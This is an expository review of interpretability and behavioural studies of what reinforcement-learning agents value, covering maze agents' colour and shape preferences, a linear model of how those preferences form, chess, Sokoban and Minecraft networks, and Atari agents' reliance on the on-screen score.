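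All the agents in a group had the same reward, network design and kinds of levels, so their differences came from the random seed. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher who trains a single agent could easily mistake an effect of the seed for a general rule about what such agents value.

### Ranking 24 objects

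Brown and Young studied the question on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, including when it had trained on one goal and then another, as language models do over several stages of training.

Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes in which every square measured 16 by 16 pixels. A training goal had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents trained on a single goal and others on two in succession. In some training stages the maze also contained a distractor, a second object that brought no reward. The tests added one colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond), making 4 × 6 = 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young tested 298 agents on every pair, which gave about 82,000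 results.

They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that chess federations use to rate players. Every object gets a score V, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that the agent picks A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A gap of 200 points gives a probability of 76%, and equal scores give 50%. Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor with a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent would more often reach nothing than go to that object. Most objects had negative scores.

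Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding pairs where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the agents' preferences are coherent in situations they never trained on. A single set of scores cannot describe a cycle. If an agent chose a red cross over a blue ring, a blue ring over a black plus, and a black plus over a red cross, each 90% of the time, the best-fitting scores would all be equal and would predict 50% for every pair. If such cycles were common, the scores would have predicted the agents' choices much less accurately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report one cycle among their 512 white-line agents, involving cyan, yellow and purple lines, but those preferences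 were so close to even that the cycle was almost certainly noise.

An agent can rank objects coherently without having anything like a desire. It might always move toward whichever object its network detects most strongly, or it might follow a fixed habit, like the agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* that nearly always took the blue key first. The ranking also doesn't show how long a detour an agent would make for its favourite object.

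### Values that persist and values that get in the way

To find the value of a single feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that had it. An agent trained on a red cross valued crosses much more than red things. An agent trained on a red diamond valued red things more than diamonds, which it preferred only weakly. Among agents trained on one goal, shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence, and agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead.

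Training on one feature could also change how much an agent valued another, even one that had never appeared in training. Brown and Young call this feature confusion. In the model they fitted to the data, training on diamonds also makes agents value circles more, while training on crosses makes them value rings less.

Agents trained in two stages kept much of what they had learned in the first. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, valued crosses afterwards but still had strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have those preferences. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents without distractors.

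Earlier values could also block new ones. When an agent had trained on another red shape before the red cross, the second stage mostly strengthened its attraction to red, and it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of training therefore mattered when the two goals shared a feature, and the agent came to value the second goal's other feature less. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

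Agents trained on more kinds of features pursued more of the test objects, so a second stage of training tended to broaden an agent's goals instead of replacing them. The training curves are consistent with this. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but sometimes it did not drop, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in the other

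The most obvious difference between the two sets of mazes is the size of the objects. In the original yellow-gem test, the agent had at most a few pixels from which to recognise a shape, but one pixel is enough to show a colour. Brown and Young's objects filled squares of 256 pixels. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the shapes were visible in the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

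The background may explain those results. Against a black background, a red line disappears from the green channel. Brown and Young's floor must have been lighter than the walls, or their agents could not have found black goals. If the floor was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, and an agent that relied on this channel would pursue crosses of either colour. Agents that relied arbitrarily on one channel could then prefer colour in one maze and shape in the other. Retraining Brown and Young's agents on a black floor with coloured walls could test this.

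The particular objects also matter. In Brown and Young's results, the diamond shape influenced agents less than red or blue did. If an agent chooses a yellow gem over a red line, that may therefore show only that this particular yellow was easier for the network to detect than this particular line.

Brown and Young attribute their result to convolutional networks' bias toward shape, and cite earlier work on image recognition. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether image networks would group an object, such as a silver tuning fork, with one of the same shape (a black tuning fork) or one of the same colour (a silver guitar capo). A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, chose the shape match 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. The strength of the bias varied greatly between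 networks that differed only in their random seed.

But Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, argue that the bias comes from the training data, not the convolutional design. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to follow one-word instructions in a three-dimensional room. They always paired a made-up word such as "dax" with a black pencil, then tested whether the agent took "dax" to mean a blue pencil or a black fork. An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words chose by colour. A notable preference for shape appeared only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because it is directly present in the pixel values, and note that ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour.

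Other studies of image networks give conflicting results. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks learned from pictures of simple shapes where several features predicted the answer equally well, and every network design tested relied on colour far more than on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) found that networks recognised pictures best when only shape remained and almost failed when only colour remained. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), however, argues that blurring a picture and distorting it remove different amounts of information. After correcting for this, it found that networks relied more on texture than on shape.

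Hill and colleagues' account does not explain the results in the new mazes either. Colour and shape predicted reward equally well there, yet shape usually had more influence. It seems too general to say that agents prefer either colour or shape. Which feature has more influence depends on how visible each one is to a particular network in a particular environment, and Brown and Young's model treats this visibility as something to measure.

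### A model of how preferences form

The model is called latent policy gradients. It ignores the network's millions of weights and replaces them with ten hidden, or latent, numbers, w. An object is a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. The agent's value for an object is

V = φ · Sw

This V is a preference score like the Elo score, but on a different scale, and is different from the critic's estimate of future reward. The saliency matrix S is a table of numbers. Its diagonal entries determine how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and the other entries allow training on one feature to affect another. The formula is linear, so the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of cross.

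In a maze with one goal, the agent pursues it with probability

Π = e^V / (1 + e^V)

Training adjusts w to increase

J = Π + τh(Π), where h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π)

The first term is the probability of getting the reward. The second, weighted by τ, is the entropy of the choice, which is greatest when the agent is undecided. Without the entropy term, V would grow without limit, because a higher V always makes success slightly more likely.

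To see where training stops, we need the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to w increases J fastest. By the chain rule, it is the product of three derivatives. Because (1 − Π)/Π equals e^(−V), the first one simplifies:

dJ/dΠ = 1 + τ log((1 − Π)/Π) = 1 − τV

dΠ/dV = Π(1 − Π)

dV/dw = Sᵀφ

Multiplying them gives

∇J = (1 − τV) Π(1 − Π) Sᵀφ

This is zero only when V = 1/τ, so training continues until the goal reaches that value. Everything in front of Sᵀφ is a single number, so w can move only along the direction Sᵀφ. That direction is perpendicular to the plane of all settings of w for which φ · Sw = 1/τ. Training therefore moves w to the nearest point on the plane, which is called a projection:

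w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The fraction contains the difference between the goal's required value and its current value. A second stage of training starts with the w from the end of the first stage and projects it onto the plane for the new goal. The formula doesn't reset w, so the agent keeps its earlier values unless the new goal changes them.

### A red cross, then a red ring

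An invented example with three features shows how this produces both persistence and inhibition. Let S be a diagonal matrix with entries 2 for cross, 1 for red and 2 for ring, and let 1/τ be 3. The agent starts with w = 0 and trains on a red cross, so φ = (1, 1, 0).

Then Sᵀφ = (2, 1, 0), and its squared length is 4 + 1 = 5. The goal's value must rise from 0 to 3, so w becomes 3/5 × (2, 1, 0) = (1.2, 0.6, 0). Multiplying by S again gives a value of 2.4 for cross and 0.6 for red, which add up to 3. Saliency affects both how far w moves and how w is converted into value, so a feature with twice the saliency ends up with four times the value. Given a blue cross worth 2.4 and a red ring worth 0.6, this agent would take the cross in about 86% of the cases where it took either.

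The agent next trains on a red ring, φ = (0, 1, 1). The ring already has a value of 0.6 because it is red, so the gap is 2.4 instead of 3. Sᵀφ is now (0, 1, 2), again with a squared length of 5, and w changes by 2.4/5 = 0.48 times this vector. The value of red rises from 0.6 to 1.08, and the value of ring rises from 0 to 1.92.

| Training history | Cross | Red | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
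| Red cross, then red ring | 2.4 | 1.08 | 1.92 |
| Blue cross, then red ring | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The last row assumes that blue has the same saliency as red. With no colour in common, the red ring's value starts at zero, and the value of the ring shape reaches 2.4. The shared colour reduces this to 1.92 because red already supplies part of the goal's required value. The value of cross stays at 2.4 in every row because training on rings in the second stage does not change it.

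Reversing the order of the red goals would leave ring at 2.4 and cross at 1.92, which reproduces the effect of order in the experiments. For an agent trained on the cross and then the ring, a red cross is worth 2.4 + 1.08 = 3.48 and a red ring 3. When this agent takes one of the two, the model predicts that it will take the cross 62% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the ring.

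A similar effect, called blocking, occurs in animal learning. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young point out that their equations closely resemble the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists use to explain blocking.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found a parallel in image networks. When an easy feature predicted the answer better than a difficult one, the difficult feature became much harder to read from the network's activations, even with a fairly flexible probe. Brown and Young inferred values from behavior alone, so their results don't show whether an agent with a blocked value for rings fails to detect rings or detects them but doesn't value them.

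A distractor changes the calculation, because the agent now has to tell two objects apart. Suppose the untrained agent in the example sees a red cross that brings reward and a red ring that doesn't. It is equally likely to pursue the cross, the ring or neither, and the first update to w is then proportional to

(2/3) × (2, 1, 0) − (1/3) × (0, 1, 2) = (4/3, 1/3, −2/3)

Red gains only half as much value as it would if the distractor were another colour, and the value of ring becomes negative. A designer who wants an agent to pursue crosses of every colour could therefore include unrewarded objects of the same colour as the rewarded crosses during training. Misplacing the coins in CoinRun also worked by making the unwanted feature less predictive of reward.

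### How far the predictions can be trusted

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the whole data set: 55 entries of S, the entropy weight τ and a common starting value for w. Once these are fixed, the model predicts any agent's choices from its training history. To see which parts of the model mattered, they compared it with simpler or altered versions. They scored each version by the average divergence between predicted and observed choices (lower is better).

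| Model | Loss on held-out training histories | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effect of one feature on another, but values for pairs of features | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
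| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model that considers only the last stage does much worse, so early training matters. The order of the stages matters less. Ignoring it barely changes the results in the first column, and Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences. The results in the second column are more impressive, because the model predicts the outcome of two-stage training without being fitted to any examples of it.

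When fit to all the data, the model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near-ties. This accuracy falls to 79.03% when the comparison leaves out runs in which the agent reached neither object. Part of the model's accuracy therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will pursue anything.

The assumption that values add up is only approximately right. Brown and Young fitted each agent's feature values directly to its choices to find the best loss any additive model could achieve, which was 0.125. Giving every object its own value instead lowered the loss to 0.092. Some agents must therefore value a combination, such as a red cross, more or less than the sum of the values of its parts. Among the versions in the table that don't let one feature affect another, adding values for pairs of features also lowers the loss, from 0.179 to 0.164.

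Every agent had the same small convolutional network and learning algorithm, and was placed in the same kind of maze. The saliencies are specific to that setting, so predicting preferences in another game would require training many agents there and measuring the saliencies again, although the equations might still apply. Brown and Young tested at most two stages of training.

They also trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes make up for this, which is reasonable for averages, such as the influence of shape over colour, but less so for individual agents. The model makes one prediction for each training history, but agents with the same history can learn to pursue different things, as the even split between red and green lines showed. A prediction of 50% would have matched that group's average while being wrong for every agent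 with a strong preference.

All ten entries in φ are colours and shapes, so these experiments could show only which external features an agent pursues. In the model, reward is the quantity that training increases, but an agent can't value reward itself instead of crosses or red things. An agent might pursue these objects only because it expects them to bring reward. Even the lasting attraction to an earlier goal doesn't rule this out, because without distractors the agent never learns that the old object no longer brings reward.

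## What chess, Sokoban and Minecraft networks represent

The agents in the mazes and platform games needed little foresight to earn their reward. Stronger players have to judge situations many moves away from any result, so their networks might contain something closer to a goal. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than the best human players.

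In AlphaZero's network, the actor is the policy head and the critic is the value head, which estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A tree search uses both outputs to explore continuations and choose a move. Training adjusts the policy head towards the moves the search ranked highest, and the value head towards the game's actual result.

Chess is a special case because an agent that pursued wins would play the same moves as one that pursued a recorded reward of 1 at the end of each game. The only reward is the result of the game, the board displays no score, and no move can change the recorded result without changing the real one. The search is also given the rules, so the program doesn't need to learn what counts as checkmate.

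### Material and king safety in AlphaZero

To find out which human concepts the network had learned, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on its activations. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with handwritten formulas for such things as material (the total worth of each side's pieces) and king safety. For each concept, the team looked for the weights w and constant b that minimise

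Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the set of activations at one layer, c is the concept's value in the position, and the sum runs over 100,000 positions from human games. The last term penalises large weights, which encourages the probe to rely on few activations. The team tested each probe on 30,000 other positions. They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved during training, and compared the results with those of probes on the raw board and on an untrained network.

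For about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, many concepts were hard for probes to read from any layer. After that, the probes' accuracy rose quickly with depth over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off. Training had therefore made these concepts much easier to read from the network's layers than from the board itself.

The probes don't show how the concepts relate to the network's estimate of the result, so the team also tried to predict that estimate from differences in piece counts:

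v̂ = tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅ + b)

Here d₁ to d₅ are the player's advantages in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Suppose a queen has a weight of 0.9 and b is zero. A one-queen lead gives tanh(0.9) = 0.72, and a two-queen lead gives tanh(1.8) = 0.95. The second queen adds less because the player was already likely to win.

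After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values human players use. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, an article on Chess.com, gives the human values as nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn.

McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six broader concepts from Stockfish. Material and space were the first to help predict the network's estimate of a position, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after 8,000 steps but did not matter much until about 32,000. ChessBase points out that material became less important as king safety became more so, much as human beginners start by counting pieces and later learn subtler judgments. The sixth concept, imbalance, had almost no weight by the end of training. Probes could detect it in the early layers but not in the last shared layer,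 so the network seems to compute it without using it to evaluate positions.

Games between saved copies of the network support this account. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, assessed them before he saw the other results. The copy from step 16,000 lost all 100 games to the copy from step 32,000, and Kramnik thought the earlier copy had a crude understanding of material. He attributed the next improvement mainly to a better understanding of king safety.

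The regression identified a prediction of success. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. Material could have a large weight because the value head uses it, or because it correlates with something else the head uses. Even if material did affect the estimate, that would not mean AlphaZero wants material, just as the coin's positive attribution in CoinRun did not mean the agent wanted coins.

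Sacrifices help test whether a chess player values material or winning, because the player gives up a piece to improve the chance of winning. Kramnik noticed that the copy of AlphaZero from training step 64,000 made long-term sacrifices that the copy from step 32,000 underestimated. This suggests that AlphaZero did not pursue material for its own sake, although it is one expert's impression and not a controlled test.

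### Looking ahead in Leela

In all 12 extreme cases where the probe for Stockfish's total score rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. These errors seem to have occurred because the network was taking the capture into account before it happened.

Stronger evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the tree search. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the team could look for signs of future moves in the activations for the squares where the pieces would land.

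In a typical puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. For each puzzle, the team made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations on one square with those from the altered position. Doing this in layer 10, on the square where the player's second move would land, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average was 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination.

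A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence that the policy depends on a representation of a future move, which is one part of a plan. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different plans, but *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

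The network learned from games in which an earlier model used search to choose its moves. It may therefore have learned to look ahead because this helps it predict the moves a search would produce, and predicting those moves is not the same as having the search's goal.

### Winning moves that Leela finds and then drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can compute a winning move and still rank another above it. They passed each layer's activations through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles.

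The look-ahead mechanism appeared to work normally in these puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%. The value head rated the position after the correct move above the one after the network's choice in 97.0% of cases.

That last figure is less direct than it seems, because the team had to make each move and run the network again on the new position to get it. The policy head receives only the position before the move, so the comparison doesn't prove that it had access to this information and failed to use it. The evidence from the layers is better, since the network still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before the final feed-forward layer.

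Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a learned preference for safe play that strengthens in the late layers. When they edited the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this kind of edit raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The edited network also solved about a third of the puzzles that the original had not solved at any layer, so the edit does more than stop the late layers from overriding earlier solutions. Part of the gain may come from more aggressive play, which these puzzles tend to reward.

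Training on the forgotten puzzles would have taught the network to play the correct moves. When the team ran the search used in training on these positions, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training objective is not at fault. Safe play is usually a good way to win, and the network still prefers it in unusual positions where safe play is not a good way to win. This resembles goal misgeneralization, but a habit of choosing safe moves would explain the behavior just as well as a goal of being safe would.

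The full engine can correct the policy, because its search also uses the value head. A standard rule for AlphaZero-style search is to explore the move with the highest

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average estimated result so far, P is its probability from the policy head, N is the total number of visits to all the moves, n is the number of visits to this move, and c controls how much the search explores.

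Suppose c is 1 and there are only two serious candidates: a quiet move with a Q of 0.2 and a P of 0.8, and a winning sacrifice with a P of 0.05 and a Q of 0 until the search tries it. The search tries the sacrifice only after 42 visits to the quiet move. If the value head then rates the sacrifice at 0.9, most further visits go to it. If the policy head had given the sacrifice a P of 0.1, the search would have tried it after 16 visits. Sandmann and colleagues found the same pattern in Leela. With enough search, the engine solved the forgotten puzzles, but it needed less search when it used the policy from the second-to-last layer.

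### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agents in these studies use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and have no built-in search or copy of the rules.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a Sokoban agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the team made the agent wait before moving, the routes became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent were still working them out.

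The team then edited the agent's plan in levels they had built with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations so that the probes would output "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits used random probes.

| Edited layer | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
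|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results locate a plan that guides the agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues also argue that the agent evaluates its plans, but their evidence for this is examples in which it abandons a blocked route or assigns a box to a different target.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network plans. They found channels in which a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. The network first activates squares next to the boxes and targets, then extends paths from both ends, a few squares at a time. Walls contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the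 weaker. When the team cleared the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they cleared the other 37.

They argue that these numbers also act as a learned value function, because they determine which path the network chooses. If so, the network's values differ from its reward. The agent loses 0.1 for every step, so it loses 0.4 more on a 12-step route than on an 8-step one. The path channels don't record this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter path meet sooner, and the team used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

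*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same network, did not find a representation of how good each plan was. It concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing the values of plans. This is compatible with the later finding, because the path channels could settle each conflict locally without computing a value for a whole plan.

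Whether this counts as locating the agent's goal depends on how the numbers in the path channels are interpreted. A high number could be a prediction that the box will go this way or an evaluation that it would be good for the box to do so, and the two nearly always agree in an agent that follows its plans. The target squares, which are features of the world, are a better candidate for a goal because the network builds its paths back from them. The 2025 paper also suggests that the value head may estimate future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate is calculated from the plan and could not be the reason the agent chose that plan.

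### A villager under the leaves

VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, starts nearly every game by going to the closest tree and chopping logs, the first step towards making a diamond pickaxe. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and logs and held it in place with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT mistook the villager for a tree and punched it to death, which takes about 20 punches.

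The team had guessed that VPT recognises trees partly by their surroundings. VPT sometimes attacked villagers who could move freely, but it stopped when they ran away. It also assigned a lower probability to attacking the pinned villager than to attacking real trees, for which the probability is often above 99.99%. When the team blocked every attack to which VPT assigned a probability below 99%, it left the villager alone and chopped a tree, but later got stuck trying to dig through grass.

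Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It could equally be a mistake in perception, since VPT may have been pursuing wood, as its designers intended, and mistaken the villager for a trunk. Either way, it attacked something that looked like a tree but would yield no wood. The study inferred this target from VPT's behaviour and did not find a representation of a goal inside the network.

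VPT may have learned to seek out trees from imitating human players rather than from reward. Before any reinforcement learning, the network learned to copy people's play from 70,000 hours of video, and human players also begin by chopping trees. It then trained with reward for more than 230,000 hours of game time. An agent trained only by imitation might make the same mistake. Testing the network from before reinforcement learning on the same villager would help separate the two influences.

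In one test of VPT's priorities, the team gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was worth 20 times as much reward as the tree. The agent chose the tree in one run and the diamond in the other, but two runs are too few to infer anything about its preferences.

### Predicting success and wanting it

A network may compute which action is best without that computation influencing what it does, just as a chess commentator can predict that White will win without caring who wins.

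Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for this gap in three language models that navigated a small grid or shopped on a simulated website. A probe read the relative value of the available actions from each model's activations. In the grid, the probe picked the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

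These figures probably overstate how often the models represented which move was better. The researchers trained the probe on correct answers, so it may have worked out some of them from map information that the models had never combined into an estimate of value. Editing the models' activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on their choices.

A different edit worked better. Luo and colleagues measured how the activations normally change when one action becomes more valuable than another, then added that change themselves. Using this edit to favour the actions the probe rated highest raised the smallest model's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%. This is causal evidence that something associated with value can influence a choice. But the team fitted the edit separately for each task, and it might make an action more prominent in the model without raising the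 model's estimate of its value.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can also identify an agent's goal if, among other things, the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Leela's policy network and VPT don't meet either of these conditions.

A more convincing test would change only the value the network assigns to a situation. In a maze, an experimenter could find the activity that accompanies high value near cheese and add it whenever the agent sees an empty corner. If the agent then took detours to the corner from many starting points, and gave up cheese to get there, high value itself would be attracting it. The edit would also have to work for other places and objects. Otherwise, it might only be making the corner look like cheese, as edits to the maze agent's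 cheese channels did. Editing the value head alone would not be enough in a network like Leela's, where the policy head doesn't receive the value head's output.

Even an agent that passed this test might want high value only as a sign of something else, such as winning. Suppose an experimenter altered a chess engine's value head to give 0.99 to every position with a knight in the corner. The engine would move its knights there whenever its search had not found a forced win. But checkmate scores 1 under the rules, so if the engine found one, it would play it, given enough search. An engine that wanted the high estimate for its own sake would decline the checkmate and keep the knight in the corner, because winning would end the game and the high estimates with it.

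## Atari agents and the score on the screen

The coin, maze and key games showed no running total of reward, so their agents had no such display to pursue. Many games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, print the player's score on the screen, and researchers usually reward the agent with the change in that score S at each step:

rₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁

If shooting a shark raises the score from 100 to 120, the reward is 20, which many training programs then reduce to 1. *OCAtari* (2023), a tool that lists the objects in each game, includes the score among them for Breakout, Seaquest, Freeway and many other games.

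A reward function can take the score from the game's memory instead of the picture. In *HackAtari* (2024), a tool for altering the games, a sample reward function reads one memory cell and gives a reward of 100 whenever the number there changes. An experimenter can therefore show the agent a false score without changing the reward. However, some Atari agents never see the score. The image preprocessing in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) removes it in most games.

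A visible score can influence training or behavior in three ways. A reward model, a network trained to predict reward, may base its predictions on the score. A policy may use the score as information about the state of the game. Or a policy may act to change the score. The agent would value the display only in this third case.

### Four false scores in Amidar

In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player moves along a grid of lines, avoids five enemies, and earns reward the first time it covers each line segment. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, trained an agent on the game and made saliency maps, which are heat maps of how strongly each part of the picture affects the network's output. One of their methods covers an object with the background colour and measures how much the output changes. The player's figure was almost always salient, and the displayed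 score was often just as salient throughout the episode.

The team then falsified the score in four ways and watched how the trained agent played. The last two columns are about how reward relates to saliency.

| Manipulation | What the display showed | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | About 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 0.000007 |
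| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Decreasing | Began at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | 0.00015 |

The results are averages over 50 samples of 1,000 steps. All four manipulations changed the reward the agent accumulated, typically because it died early. Atrey and colleagues note that the agent played worse particularly under the two that scrambled the order of the scores, reset and random. The policy therefore depends on the displayed score. Yet the score's saliency over time stayed very close to the original under every manipulation.

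The correlations are between the change in reward and the change in saliency, each measured against the original run. Even the largest, 0.274, means that one accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the other. Atrey and colleagues write that the correlations were insignificant for all but one manipulation, but by their own p-values only the fixed-score result was insignificant. The p-values are also hard to trust, because they match a calculation that treats 1,000 time steps as independent observations, although neighbouring steps in a game are very similar. After an agent died, the team kept its last reward and set the saliency to zero, so early deaths alone could produce some correlation.

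Saliency can stay the same while play gets worse. Suppose a displayed score of 120 adds 0.3 to the network's preference for turning left, and a score of 45 adds 0.3 to its preference for turning right. Covering either number changes the output by 0.3, so both are equally salient. But if the agent should turn left and the screen shows a false 45, it may turn right into an enemy.

### The score as reward or as a bookmark

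Atrey and colleagues offer two explanations for the score's saliency. The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it may have built a lookup table that links each score to an action. Such a table can work because Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result.

*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes the rebuilt Atari games that made the score experiment possible, and reports that Amidar's enemies appear to move in fixed loops whatever the player does. An agent that repeats one route will therefore reach a score of 120 at the same place every time, with the enemies in the same positions. The agent can then use the score to track its place in a memorised route.

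The early deaths better fit the bookmark explanation, in which the agent uses the score to track its place in its route. A false score would then make it play moves from the wrong part of the route, and a wrong move near an enemy is fatal. An agent that wanted the score to rise would have no obvious reason to die sooner when the display was wrong, because covering new segments would still be the only way it had learned to raise the score.

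Training also does little to make the critic raise its estimate just because the score has gone up. The critic estimates only future reward, and by the time the displayed score rises, the agent has already received the reward for it. If the agent usually earns 500 points in a run, the reward still to come falls from 380 when the display shows 120 to 100 when it shows 400, ignoring discounting. A high score can therefore lower the estimate, much as a full inventory did for the Crafter agent.

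This may be why critics attend to the score. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent that has to select which parts of the screen to process. It often selected the score, which the team describes as important for calculating the value function. Unusually, this agent also receives its previous reward as an input, so it didn't need the displayed score to detect a reward.

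Other experiments suggest that Atari agents memorise routes. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) started a trained Amidar agent on a board with one line segment already filled in. This left the agent at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. Atrey and colleagues also cite a test by Annasamy and Sycara, who put an extra pellet beside the usual path of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its moves from training.

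An agent can even learn a route from the on-screen display alone. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the character runs to the right. The reward was progress to the right, which the scoreboard did not show, yet saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard's timer. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the same training reward of 5,000, presumably by learning which moves to make at which time.

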